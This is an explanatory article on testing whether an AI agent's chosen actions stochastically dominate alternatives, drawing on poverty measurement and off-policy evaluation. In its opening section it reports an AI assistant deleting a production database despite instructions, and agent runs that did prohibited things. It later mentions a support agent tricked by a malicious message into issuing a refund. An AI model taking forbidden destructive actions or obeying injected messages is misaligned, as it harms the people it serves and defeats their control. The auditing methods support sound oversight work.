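# Testing whether an AI agent's decisions stochastically dominate the alternatives

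## What stochastic dominance means and why an auditor would test for it

One probability distribution of outcomes stochastically dominates another, in the most common sense of the term, when everyone who prefers more to less would choose it, whatever their attitude to risk. Forms of the idea go back to at least 1932, according to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, but researchers in economics, finance and statistics developed it mainly from 1969–1970 onwards. Economists then built statistical tests for dominance to compare incomes and poverty between countries and years. The same tests apply to the decisions of an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision. An auditor can collect outcomes from many runs with the action the agent chose and many with an action it passed over, then test whether the first set dominates the second.

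Testing for stochastic dominance makes sense because an agent's outcomes vary even on the same task. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday office work, includes 94 tasks with three scored runs each. The best agent solved 84.0% of them at least once but only 50.0% every time. In half of the 32 tasks with mixed results, a failing run did something the task prohibited. Averages hide these differences. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that agent evaluation focuses on mean success rates, which count a harmless formatting error and a deleted file equally as failures. They list an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

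### The refund example and first-order dominance

In a hypothetical example, an agent pursues refunds for a customer. A rollout is one complete run of the agent, from the start of a case to a scored outcome. In each rollout, the customer loses $50 (for example, to fees), breaks even, or recovers $50 or $100. The agent chose action C over an alternative, A. A third action, a risky variant of C, recovers $100 more often than C but also loses $50 more often.

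| Action | | −50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative (A) | probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 35 |
| | CDF | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 | |
| Chosen action (C) | probability | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 47.5 |
| | CDF | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 | |
| Risky variant of C | probability | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 49 |
| | CDF | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1 | |

The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(z), is the probability that the outcome is z or lower, where z is the outcome level, or threshold, at which we compare two actions. For the chosen action, F_C(0) = 0.30, so the customer ends up no better off than before in three out of ten rollouts.

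C dominates A at first order when F_C(z) ≤ F_A(z) at every threshold z. Davidson (2006), in *Stochastic Dominance*, acknowledges that this definition looks the wrong way round, but it is correct because the CDF gives the probability of an outcome at or below a threshold, so a lower curve means bad results are less likely. In the refund example, the chosen action's curve is lower at the first three thresholds (0.05 against 0.10, 0.30 against 0.40, and 0.70 against 0.80) and both curves reach 1 at the top, so the chosen action dominates.

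The link with preferences runs through expected utility. A utility function u gives each outcome a number for how much a person values it, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Rearranging the two averages for C and A gives

E[u(C)] − E[u(A)] = 0.05 × [u(0) − u(−50)] + 0.10 × [u(50) − u(0)] + 0.10 × [u(100) − u(50)].

The multipliers are the gaps between the two CDFs, F_A − F_C, at the first three thresholds. Each bracket is the utility gained by moving up one step, which is never negative for a person who prefers more money to less. The sum therefore cannot be negative, however steeply or gently that person's utility rises. Conversely, if F_C were higher than F_A at some threshold z, a person who cared only about ending above z would prefer A. So C first-order dominates A exactly when C's expected utility is at least as high as A's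 for every increasing utility function. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) states this result for distributions of any shape.

### Why a higher mean is not enough

For a person who values every dollar equally, u(z) = z, and the formula gives the difference between the two means, here 12.5 dollars. Dominance therefore implies a mean at least as high. But a higher mean does not imply dominance. The risky variant has the highest mean of the three actions, yet it dominates neither of the others because its CDF starts above both of theirs, at 0.12.

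Suppose a customer scores each 50 dollars gained as 1 and a loss of 50 dollars as −L. The expected utility of the risky variant exceeds that of the alternative by 0.30 − 0.02L, which is negative only if L is above 15, and few people mind a small loss that much. It exceeds that of the chosen action, C, by 0.10 − 0.07L, which is negative once L passes about 1.43. A customer who minds losing 50 dollars one and a half times as much as she enjoys gaining 50 should therefore prefer C, although its mean is lower. A customer with L = 1 should prefer the risky variant. Both preferences are reasonable, and the probabilities alone can't show that either customer is wrong.

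When two CDFs cross like this, neither distribution dominates. Dominance is therefore a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Second-order dominance ranks some of the remaining pairs by considering only the preferences of people who dislike risk. It compares the areas under the CDFs from the lowest outcome up to z. C dominates A at second order when its area is no larger than A's at every z. Davidson shows that this area is the average shortfall below z, where outcomes above z count as a shortfall of zero.

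C second-order dominates A exactly when everyone whose utility function is increasing and concave would accept C over A. Concave means that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, which is how expected utility theory represents dislike of risk. The result follows from a simple kind of utility function that rises dollar for dollar up to z and is flat afterwards. Its expected value equals z minus the average shortfall below z, so everyone with a utility of this kind would accept C if its average shortfall is no larger than A's at every z. Weighted sums of these functions, with different values of z, can reproduce any increasing concave utility over a bounded range of outcomes. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023), an early use of both first- and second-order dominance to compare language models, relies on the same result.

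*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the gain with two bets on a fair coin. The first pays 10 on heads and costs 1 on tails. The second pays 1,000,010 on heads and costs 1,000,001 on tails. Both are worth 4.5 on average. Neither dominates at first order, since a gambler who cares only about becoming a millionaire would prefer the second. If the stakes are dollars, the first dominates at second order, and every risk-averse bettor can choose it over the second.

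The risky variant still dominates neither of the other two actions at second order. Its average shortfalls below thresholds of 0, 50 and 100 dollars are 6, 18.5 and 51 dollars, compared with 5, 25 and 65 for the alternative and 2.5, 17.5 and 52.5 for the chosen action. The variant fails against both at the 0-dollar threshold, where its shortfall is the largest. An action that is more likely than another to produce the worst outcome cannot dominate it at either order, because there are no lower outcomes where it could have built up an offsetting advantage. The other two actions don't dominate the variant either, because both have lower means.

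Background risk can change whether one gamble dominates another. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that, for any finite set of gambles, there is an independent background risk that, when added to each gamble, makes those with higher means dominate those with lower means. A large company that handles thousands of refunds and faces many bigger uncertainties might therefore have reason to go by the mean. But the theorem does not show that any particular company faces such a risk, and a customer with one claim and little savings probably does not.

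### Where the tests come from

Economists could not agree where poverty begins, so they needed a ranking that would hold wherever the line was drawn. Atkinson (1987), in *On the Measurement of Poverty*, recounts a 1920 inquiry into dock workers' pay. The British statistician Arthur Bowley, giving evidence for the employers, described a minimum basket of goods. The union leader Ernest Bevin bought the recommended diet and brought a few scraps of bacon, fish and bread into court on a plate. He asked Bowley whether this was enough breakfast for a man who had to carry heavy bags of grain all day. Bowley called his own poverty line "arbitrary, but intelligible".

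The choice of poverty line still has a large effect on poverty estimates. In June 2025 the World Bank replaced its international poverty line of 2.15 dollars a day, in 2017 prices, with one of 3 dollars a day, in 2021 prices, and its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose by 125 million. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that this increase did not mean the world had become poorer.

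The most common measure of poverty is the headcount ratio, the share of people whose income is at or below the poverty line. If the line is z, the headcount ratio is F(z). One income distribution therefore dominates another at first order exactly when its headcount ratio is no higher at every possible poverty line. Two people who disagree about the line can then agree about which distribution has less poverty. The World Bank's textbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* adds that, under first-order dominance, the standard measures of the depth of poverty also rank the two distributions the same way.

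Atkinson applied the idea to the United States, using poverty lines from 50% to 150% of the official one (from 75% for 1974, where the data were thinner). The headcount curves for 1979 and 1982 did not cross, so poverty had risen between those years at every line in the range. The curves for 1974 and 1979 crossed at the official line. The headcount was lower in 1974 than in 1979 below that line and higher above it. He then compared the poverty deficit, which adds up how far incomes fall short of the line and is therefore a second-order comparison. By that measure, poverty had risen between 1974 and 1979 for a range of lines on both sides of the official one.

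A second disagreement concerned welfare. A social welfare function scores a whole society by adding up a utility for each person's income, and people differ over how much more a dollar should count when it goes to someone poor. The mathematics is the same as for gambles. If one income distribution first-order dominates another, every such function that increases with income ranks it at least as high. If it second-order dominates, the same holds for every such function that also gives each further dollar a smaller weight. Suppose a richer person gives money to a poorer one and remains the richer of the two. The new distribution second-order dominates the old one but doesn't first-order dominate it, because the giver is worse off. In *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Dominance and for the Measurement of Poverty*, Davidson and Duclos (1999) cite uncertainty about which poverty line and which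 index to use as the motive for their statistical methods.

*Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (Elias and Tabri, 2024) tests whether poverty in Australia fell between 2001 and 2002 at every poverty line in a stated range. About a third of the sampled households did not respond in the first year, and without any assumption about the missing incomes, the data are not enough to rank the two years by poverty. An auditor has a similar problem when some rollouts crash and return no score.

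### From poverty lines to principals

An auditor can reuse the whole framework by redefining its terms. Households become rollouts, and incomes become scored outcomes. The poverty line becomes the threshold below which an outcome counts as bad, and the headcount becomes the share of rollouts that fall below it. The social welfare function becomes the utility function of the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts.

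The auditor may also know the outcomes in dollars without knowing how much the principal dislikes the bad ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree that a new restaurant without reservations is more than twice as good as a mediocre one that takes bookings, and that the chance of a table at the new one is about even. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew their tastes and the odds, but not their attitudes to risk, could not plan dinner for both. An auditor who assumed one utility function could likewise get the principal's attitude to risk wrong. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) shows, using public records of agents' performance, that including costs in the utility rule can change which agent comes out best. If the chosen action stochastically dominates the alternatives,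 the auditor doesn't have to choose a utility function, because the finding holds for both Nate and Kate, and for a principal whose attitude to risk she doesn't know.

First-order dominance remains a useful test in at least one important case where people are not expected-utility maximisers. Clatterbuck and colleagues believe people are not, and prefer to treat risk aversion as separate from utility. Risk-weighted expected utility, one of the alternative theories they describe, keeps the steps in utility but replaces the probability of reaching each step with an increasing function of that probability. An action that is at least as likely to clear every threshold therefore still scores at least as high.

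The drawback of this robustness is that the comparison may yield no ranking, as happens with some real data. *Testing for Poverty Dominance* (2008) reports that the yearly income CDFs for Canada in 1996, 1999 and 2002 cross in their lower tails, much as the risky variant's curve crosses the others. An auditor who finds such a crossing learns that whether the agent chose well depends on how the principal feels about the worst outcomes, which someone will have to ask the principal.

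### What a statistical test adds

The probabilities in the refund example are known because they are invented, but a real auditor has only a sample of rollouts and the CDFs she can draw from it. With 20 rollouts of each action, the chosen action will show more 50-dollar losses than the alternative about 17% of the time, even though its true rate of such losses is half as high. A sample can also suggest dominance where there is none, and this error matters more to an auditor. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008) warns that the true curves may cross even when the sample curves do not.

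A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement about the true distributions that the auditor keeps unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The p-value measures that evidence. It is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as far from the null as the one observed. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) tests the null that the choice of language model makes no difference to the returns that agents earn. The researchers randomly shuffled the model labels among agents that had received the same prompt and recomputed the difference in mean returns after each shuffle. The p-value was the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. If only 1 shuffle in 100 produced a difference that large, the null would look doubtful.

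The auditor rejects the null when the p-value falls below a limit fixed in advance, often 0.05. The size of a test is the probability that it rejects a true null, and a sound test keeps this at or below the chosen limit. Its power is the probability that it rejects a false null. Power grows with the number of rollouts and with the distance between the true distributions, and it is often low. When Huang compared the ten top-ranked agents on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified pair by pair, 39 of the 45 pairs had no clear winner under a rule that also required a gap of two percentage points. Those comparisons used a single success rate for each agent, whereas a dominance test has to compare whole curves.

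Comparing whole curves also makes it harder to work out how much chance alone could change the result. The bootstrap is a common remedy. The auditor treats her sample as a stand-in for the population, draws from it at random with replacement until she has a new sample of the same size, recomputes her statistic, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recomputed values estimates how much the statistic would vary from one batch of rollouts to the next. *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance* (Barrett and Donald, 2003) uses simulation and the bootstrap for this purpose when testing dominance beyond the first order, and focuses mainly on incomes.

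What a test can show depends on whether dominance is the null hypothesis or the conclusion the auditor hopes to reach. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compared OpenAI's model GPT-4o with people on tests of emotion recognition. Its first-order test rejected the null that humans dominate GPT-4o (p < 0.001) and did not reject the null that GPT-4o dominates humans (p = 0.86). The paper concludes that GPT-4o dominates. The first result shows that humans do not dominate, but the second shows only that the data contain no strong evidence against dominance by GPT-4o. A test with little power would often give the same result even if the two curves crossed.

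## What the chosen action is compared with

A dominance test needs outcomes for both the chosen action and the alternative, but an agent's log records an outcome only for the chosen action. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out the same gap in medicine. A hospital's records show how a patient fared on the treatment the doctor chose, but not how that patient would have fared on another.

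The log may include cases in which the agent took the alternative, but those cases usually differ from the rest because agents choose actions for reasons. Suppose a support agent can answer a ticket itself or pass it to a person, and half of all tickets are easy. Passing a ticket on resolves 90% of easy tickets and 50% of hard ones. Answering resolves 80% and 40%, so it is ten points worse for both kinds. If the agent answers 90% of the easy tickets but only 10% of the hard ones, the log will show a success rate of 76% for answering and 54% for passing on. Answering looks better in the log because the agent answered mostly easy tickets and passed on mostly hard ones. An auditor can avoid this mistake by replaying the same situation, assigning actions at random, or reweighting the logged outcomes.

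### Replaying the same situation

In a replay, the auditor restores the environment to its state just before the decision, executes C, lets the agent finish the task and scores the result. She repeats this until she has enough rollouts, then does the same with A. She uses the two sets of scores to estimate each action's CDF in that situation.

She should also rerun the chosen action instead of relying on its logged outcome. A single outcome doesn't show the distribution of outcomes, and if she picked the case because it went badly, that outcome isn't typical. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 78 failed runs from a simulated back office of an online retailer, keeping only tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. They restored each run to the point before its first irreversible action and let the agent repeat that action five times. They discarded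 16 of the 78 runs because the agent succeeded in more than one of the five replays.

Replay assumes that the restored state is complete. Canale and Soulis re-executed every recorded action and checked that every observation matched the original byte for byte. Small omissions can spoil the comparison. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a physics simulator in which many levels require objects to stay in contact for some time, so a snapshot has to include the contact timers as well as the positions.

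Replay is harder for office agents, because they change things on other companies' servers. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary checkpoints restore an agent's local files and processes but not remote services. If an agent has updated a remote database and written a local report about it, restoring the checkpoint removes the report but leaves the database changed, so the replay starts from a situation that never existed. The paper's system records an action to reverse each supported remote change and runs those actions when it rolls back. This works only where the service offers a way to undo the change, and an email that a customer has already read can't be undone. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) studies a support agent that a malicious message tricks into issuing a refund, but it uses mock tools and leaves real side effects out of scope. An auditor who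 does the same learns about the mock environment and has to argue separately that the real one behaves like it.

The result also depends on which agent finishes the task. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, have the same unchanged agent complete both branches, and stress that the measured value of an action is relative to that agent. An alternative that needs careful follow-up may do badly only because this agent follows up carelessly. Using the same agent for both branches is usually right for an audit of that agent, but a poor result doesn't show that the alternative itself was a bad idea.

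Replaying decisions takes many runs. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) used 27,520 continuations to study 172 decisions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Zhang ran the chosen action and each of four alternatives 16 times in each of two independent batches. With 16 runs per action, the interval for the difference in success between the chosen action and the average alternative excluded zero for only 3 of the 172 decisions.

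Meng and colleagues save money by replaying a random subset. A model first predicts the difference d between the two actions' scores for every decision. The researchers then replay each decision with a known probability q, observe a difference D, and use

d + (D − d)/q

as the estimate for that decision. Decisions they do not replay keep the prediction d. If the prediction is 0.1, the replay probability 0.25 and the observed difference 1, the estimate is 0.1 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.7, which is absurd for a single decision whose score can only be 0 or 1. The average over the random selection is nevertheless correct, even with a poor prediction, as long as the researchers fix the prediction before they see the replays. An auditor could estimate the gap between two CDFs in the same way, by scoring each rollout 1 if its outcome is at or below a threshold z and 0 otherwise.

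### Assigning actions at random

An auditor who can't reset the environment can randomise live decisions instead. At each eligible decision, a random draw selects C or A with probabilities she fixed in advance, and the agent continues from there. Because the draw doesn't depend on the case, the two groups of cases differ only by chance, and their outcomes estimate F_C and F_A directly. In the ticket example, a fair draw would give success rates of about 60% for answering and 70% for passing on, which ranks the two actions correctly.

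Random assignment requires that the action in one case not affect the outcome of another. For instance, passing on half of all tickets might overwhelm the staff, making A look worse than it would be if the agent used it sparingly. Random assignment also requires giving real customers the action that looked worse at the time. Huang and colleagues note that such experiments can be prohibitively expensive or unethical. The distributions it estimates are for the whole mix of cases, whereas a replay estimates them for one situation.

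### Reweighting logged outcomes

Some agents already choose with a degree of randomness, and an auditor who knows the probabilities can use the log itself. Let β(A|x) be the probability that the agent takes A in context x, meaning everything it knew when it chose. With n logged cases, where case i has context x_i and outcome Y_i, the reweighted estimate of the alternative's CDF is

F̂_A(z) = (1/n) × Σ w_i × 1{Y_i ≤ z}.

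The weight w_i is 1/β(A|x_i) if the agent took A in case i and 0 if it did not. The indicator 1{Y_i ≤ z} is 1 when the outcome is z or lower and 0 otherwise. If the agent took A when it had a 10% chance of doing so, that case counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar cases in which the agent did something else.

Suppose the ticket log has 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard tickets. The agent passed on 100 easy tickets, 10 of which failed, and 900 hard tickets, 450 of which failed. The estimated failure rate for passing on is (10/0.1 + 450/0.9)/2,000 = 0.30, which is correct. Without weighting, the estimate was 0.46.

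Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend the estimator to whole sequences of actions. At each step, they divide the probability of the logged action under the policy of interest by its probability under the policy that produced the log. The weight is the product of these ratios. They prove that the estimate is correct on average and that its largest error across all thresholds shrinks to zero as the log grows. They also construct a band that contains the entire true CDF with a chosen probability.

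These guarantees hold only if the probabilities are known and the log contains enough cases of the alternative. If the agent takes A once in a thousand decisions, a log of 2,000 cases will contain about two, and each will raise the estimated CDF by 0.5. There is a 14% chance that the log will contain none. If the agent never takes A, reweighting can't help. Long tasks are harder because the ratios multiply across steps, so a ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about a million. Huang and colleagues discuss several repairs. Dividing by the sum of the weights, or capping the estimate at 1, keeps the CDF between 0 and 1 but adds some bias. A "doubly robust" estimator starts from a model of the outcomes and uses the weighted data only to correct it, which reduces the variance when the model is good.

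When the agent's action probabilities are unknown, the auditor has to estimate them from the log. The doubly robust estimator still converges to the true value if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities converge to the truth. But both can be wrong, particularly if the agent acted on information missing from the log.

All of these assumptions are harder to meet with language models, since an action may be a whole paragraph that the model would hardly ever write twice. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared 13 estimators on 4,961 prompts from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, using five language-model configurations and reference scores from GPT-5. Estimators that scored newly generated responses ordered pairs of configurations correctly 94% of the time. Reweighting the logged responses ordered 38% of pairs correctly in its self-normalised form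 and 47% with stabilised weights, no better than chance. Only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in the range typical of a meaningfully different configuration. The computed probabilities were also unreliable. Every ratio should have been 1 for a copy of the logging model, but the ratios varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual size.

That study used single responses. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested agents that act over many turns, using six configurations from four benchmarks. They tried to predict how well a new agent would do from other agents' logs. To get versions of known quality, they replaced between 0% and 100% of the new agent's actions with random ones and ran each version in the real environment. The probability ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.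 Plain reweighting tended to rank the versions backwards, with a mean rank correlation of −0.61 (1 is the correct order and −1 the exact reverse). The researchers' own method, which learns a simulator of the environment from the logs and runs the new agent inside it, reached +0.82.

The simulator result is promising, but most configurations had only five versions to rank, and the study ranked them by average return. A simulator could rank the averages correctly and still produce the worst outcome too often or too rarely, which would be enough to invalidate a dominance test. For now, reweighting is useful to an auditor mainly when the agent picks from a short list, such as which tool to call, and the system saved the probabilities at the time. In most other cases, the auditor will need new rollouts.

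### Dominance and individual cases

An action can dominate another at first order and still do worse in some states. Suppose two states are equally likely. C yields 1 in the first and 3 in the second, while A yields 2 in the first and 0 in the second. C dominates A at first order because its possible outcomes are 1 and 3 and A's are 0 and 2, but C does worse in the first state. Statewise dominance is a stronger condition, which requires C to do at least as well as A in every state.

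The auditor can't work out from the two CDFs how often C does worse than A, because they don't show which outcomes of C occur with which outcomes of A. *Loss aversion and the welfare ranking of policy interventions* uses mathematical limits called Makarov bounds to deal with this problem for government programmes that leave some households better off and others worse off. In the refund example, C can pay less than A only if C pays less than 50 dollars, which happens 30% of the time, or A pays more than 50, which happens 20% of the time. With the same probabilities in the table, the chosen action could therefore be the worse one in up to half of all cases, or in none.

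Replays narrow this range less than one might hope, because they give both actions the same starting point but not the same random events afterwards. Shah explains that it is hard to share random draws between two branches once their conversations diverge. Pairwise comparison works best in a fully deterministic simulator like the one in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*. A principal who cares only about final results can ignore the pairing, but it can matter to someone who already had A's result, because they might feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. The welfare paper develops a separate form of dominance for such people.

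A good decision can also have a bad outcome. In the refund example, the chosen action loses the customer 50 dollars in 5% of rollouts. If we independently draw one rollout of each action, the chosen action pays less than the alternative in 27.5% of pairs. A single outcome, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent chose well.

Hindsight makes this error easier to make. Canale and Soulis asked language models to rescue failing runs by replacing a single action. In one track the models saw the whole run and knew it had failed, while in the other they saw it as it unfolded, without knowing the outcome. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best in the first track but the weakest of five models in the second, where it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs. An auditor who has read the whole failed run may likewise think of an alternative that nobody had reason to prefer at the time.

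### Dominance within a context

Pooling cases can hide a context in which the agent chooses badly. Suppose C succeeds 90% of the time in one context and A succeeds 60% of the time. In a second, equally common context, C succeeds 40% of the time and A 50%. Overall, C succeeds 65% of the time and A 55%. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the action with the higher success rate has first-order dominance, so C dominates A in the pooled data. But an agent that used C in the first context and A in the second would succeed 70% of the time.

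If the contexts fall into a few categories, such as types of refund claim, the auditor can run an ordinary dominance test within each, although testing many contexts raises the risk of a false alarm. A continuous context, such as the size of the claim, is harder because few rollouts will have exactly the value she cares about. *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points* (Bugni, Canay and Kim, 2026) provides a test for this case, with the null hypothesis that F_C(z|x) ≤ F_A(z|x) at every threshold z, for a chosen context x.

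To test the null for claims of 500 dollars, the auditor takes, say, the 20 rollouts of C and the 20 rollouts of A with claims closest to 500. She plots the CDF of each group and finds the largest amount by which C's curve rises above A's. She rejects the null if this gap exceeds a critical value that depends only on the two group sizes and the significance level, so she doesn't need the bootstrap. With 20 rollouts in each group and a 5% significance level, the gap must be at least 0.40. The context above in which C succeeds 40% of the time and A 50% has a true gap of only 0.10, so a test with so few rollouts would usually miss it.

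The test assumes that the distributions change smoothly enough for claims near 500 dollars to stand in for claims of exactly 500 dollars. It allows outcomes with only a few possible values, as in the refund example, though it then rejects true nulls less often than the limit permits. It also requires independent samples, so it can't be used on pairs of replays from the same case. Bugni and colleagues distinguish their test from tests that check dominance over a whole range of contexts at once, which an auditor with no particular context in mind would need.

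### Rollouts that return no score

Some rollouts crash or run out of time. Counting them all as failures can be badly wrong. In Canale and Soulis's experiments, 31 first attempts reached the step limit, but 26 of them had already completed the task. Dropping such rollouts can be just as misleading if one action leads to longer and riskier runs than the other. The auditor should first score whatever she can from the final state of the environment. If an action causes a crash, she should score what the principal is left with, since the crash is part of that action's outcome.

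For the remaining rollouts she can use worst-case bounds. Suppose a share m of an action's rollouts have no score, and F(z) is the CDF of those that do. The true CDF at z is at least (1 − m)F(z), which it equals if all the missing outcomes are above z, and at most (1 − m)F(z) + m, which it equals if they are all at or below z. C certainly dominates A if C's upper bound is no higher than A's lower bound at every threshold below the best possible outcome. The best possible outcome itself doesn't need checking because both CDFs equal 1 there.

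The table applies this to the refund example, assuming that the example's probabilities are those of the scored rollouts and that both actions lose the same share of rollouts.

| Threshold | C, upper bound (3% missing) | A, lower bound (3% missing) | C, upper bound (10% missing) | A, lower bound (10% missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.079 | 0.097 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 0.321 | 0.388 | 0.370 | 0.360 |
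| 50 | 0.709 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.720 |

Dominance holds when 3% of the rollouts are missing but not when 10% are. The lowest threshold sets the limit, about 4.8%, because the gap between the curves is smallest there.

Weaker assumptions can settle some comparisons. Elias and Tabri include one that allows only a stated fraction of the missing outcomes to differ from the observed ones. If 10% of rollouts are missing but at most 30% of those differ from the observed ones, the bounds are the same as for 3% missing, and the chosen action dominates again. In the Australian income survey, worst-case bounds could not rank the two years. Under an assumption of this kind, the whole range of possible 2002 curves lay below the range for 2001, which suggested that poverty had fallen. The data can't confirm such an assumption, so an auditor should report how large the fraction can get before her conclusion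 changes.

### The outcome measure and the list of alternatives

These comparisons all assume that the score is sound. Rescaling the score doesn't affect first-order dominance as long as the outcomes stay in the same order, but second-order dominance also depends on the distances between outcomes. Neither test is reliable if the score favours one action for the wrong reasons. Many evaluations use a language model as the judge, and Landesberg and Narayan warn that such judges often reward long or flattering answers, which can reverse a ranking. In 50 repetitions of their experiment, 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value.

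To fix this, they have experts, or another trusted source, score a small sample, and use it to estimate the average outcome for each judge score. They then check whether the average prediction is still right for each new configuration. A deliberately unhelpful configuration failed this check. A correct average is not enough for dominance tests, however, because predicted averages vary less than real outcomes. The rare disasters that an auditor most needs to see may not show up in their CDF, so she should also compare the tails with trusted scores.

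The choice of alternatives limits the conclusion just as much, because an agent looks good when compared with bad options. Zhang's results cover only the four alternatives he sampled for each decision. He also compared the chosen action with their average, which is a weaker test than comparing it with each one. An action that succeeds 60% of the time beats the average of four alternatives that succeed 80%, 50%, 40% and 30% of the time, even though the first alternative is better.

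Meng and colleagues draw each alternative using only what the agent had seen before the decision, without looking at the action it chose. They warn that otherwise the standard would depend on that action, and a bad decision could look good. Comparing the agent with the best alternative can instead make a good decision look bad, because the best of several noisy results is partly lucky. Zhang dealt with this by choosing the best alternative from one batch of rollouts and measuring it on another. In 30 failed runs, at the decisions where the agent had been least confident, the alternatives chosen this way succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than a rerun of the original action.

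Even a long list of alternatives can omit a better action. Canale and Soulis had 13 models propose a replacement action for each of 62 failed runs, and in 5 of the runs no proposal helped. Those 5 runs may have been beyond saving by any single action, or a successful action may have existed that none of the models proposed.

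## Tests that start by assuming dominance

Once an auditor has scored rollouts of both actions, she can start from the null hypothesis that C dominates A and look for evidence against it. Lee and Whang (2023) note in *PySDTest*, a guide to their software for such tests, that most of the literature has used this null. The null is false if C's true curve is higher than A's at even one threshold, so the usual test measures the largest amount by which C's sample curve rises above A's.

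### The one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

With n rollouts of C and m rollouts of A, the auditor computes

λ = √(nm/(n + m)) × max over z of [F̂_C(z) − F̂_A(z)],

where the hats mark the sample CDFs. She needs to check only the outcomes that occurred in C's rollouts, because C's curve rises nowhere else. The square root corrects for sample size. Chance gaps between two sample curves shrink as the samples grow, and the square root grows at the same rate, so λ from 50 rollouts is comparable with λ from 5,000. The test is one-sided because gaps in C's favour don't count against the null.

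For first-order dominance and large samples, the p-value is approximately

p = exp(−2λ²).

It falls below 0.05 when λ is above about 1.22.

The formula comes from counting paths. Suppose there are n rollouts of each action and no two outcomes are equal. The auditor sorts all 2n outcomes from worst to best and draws a path that goes up one step for each outcome of C and down one step for each outcome of A. The path starts and ends at zero, and its height at any point is n times the gap between the two sample curves. If the two actions have the same distribution, every ordering is equally likely. To count the orderings whose path reaches height k, she flips the rest of each path upside down from the moment it first gets there. Every flipped path ends at height 2k, and every path that ends at 2k is the flipped version of exactly one original. This gives

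p = (2n choose n + k) / (2n choose n).

With 20 rollouts of each action and a gap of 0.40, k is 8 and p is 0.0405. The approximation gives 0.0408. With a gap of 0.35, p is 0.087, so the earlier test for refund claims near 500 dollars needed a gap of at least 0.40.

### Why equal distributions are the hardest case

The calculation assumes that C and A have the same distribution, but the null also allows C to be better. A valid test must keep the false rejection rate at or below 5% in all of these cases, and false rejections are most likely when the distributions are equal.

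If C dominates A, replacing each outcome of C with the outcome at the same percentile of A's distribution never raises it. C's sample curve therefore rises or stays where it was, and λ can't fall. The replaced outcomes have A's distribution, so the test is at least as likely to reject when the two distributions are equal as when C dominates. Econometricians call equality the least favourable case, and a critical value that limits false rejections to the chosen rate in that case does so for the whole null.

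The same argument shows why the formula is conservative for discrete outcomes. With four possible outcomes, the two curves can differ at only three thresholds, so the auditor sees the path's height at three points and may miss its peak. The formula overstates the p-value because it is based on the peak of the whole path. Bugni and colleagues derive a smaller critical value for outcomes with few possible values.

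### A false claim that survives

In the refund example, the risky variant does not dominate the alternative, because it loses 50 dollars slightly more often (12% against 10%). Suppose an auditor tests the null that it does dominate, with 460 rollouts of each action, and the sample frequencies match the true probabilities. The largest excess is 0.02 and the square root of 460 × 460/920 is 15.2, so λ is about 0.30 and p is about 0.83. The test does not come close to rejecting the false null. The auditor would need about 7,500 rollouts of each action for an observed violation of 0.02 to be significant at 5%.

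Part of the problem is that the formula doesn't account for the outcomes being discrete. If she works out how λ varies when both actions have the same four-outcome distribution, the p-value falls to about 0.45, and about 3,900 rollouts of each would be enough. The rest of the problem is that the violation is in the tail. Sample CDFs vary most near the middle of a distribution, so the critical value has to allow for chance gaps there, even though the variant is clearly better in that region.

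### From McFadden to Barrett and Donald

The economist Daniel McFadden proposed this test for dominance in 1989. For first-order dominance, he could use a limiting distribution that the mathematician Nikolai Smirnov had derived fifty years earlier. For second-order dominance, he proposed a statistic equal to the largest amount by which the area under one sample CDF exceeds the area under the other. Perez (2018), in *Nonparametric Tests for Bivariate Stochastic Dominance without Continuity Assumptions*, recounts that McFadden did not fully work out how this statistic behaves.

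Second-order dominance is harder to test because it depends on the distances between outcomes. The path above uses only their order, so for continuous outcomes one formula covers every distribution. The second-order statistic compares average shortfalls, which are much noisier for an action that occasionally loses 5,000 dollars than for one that occasionally loses 50. Its critical value therefore depends on the unknown distributions, and no single table works for all of them.

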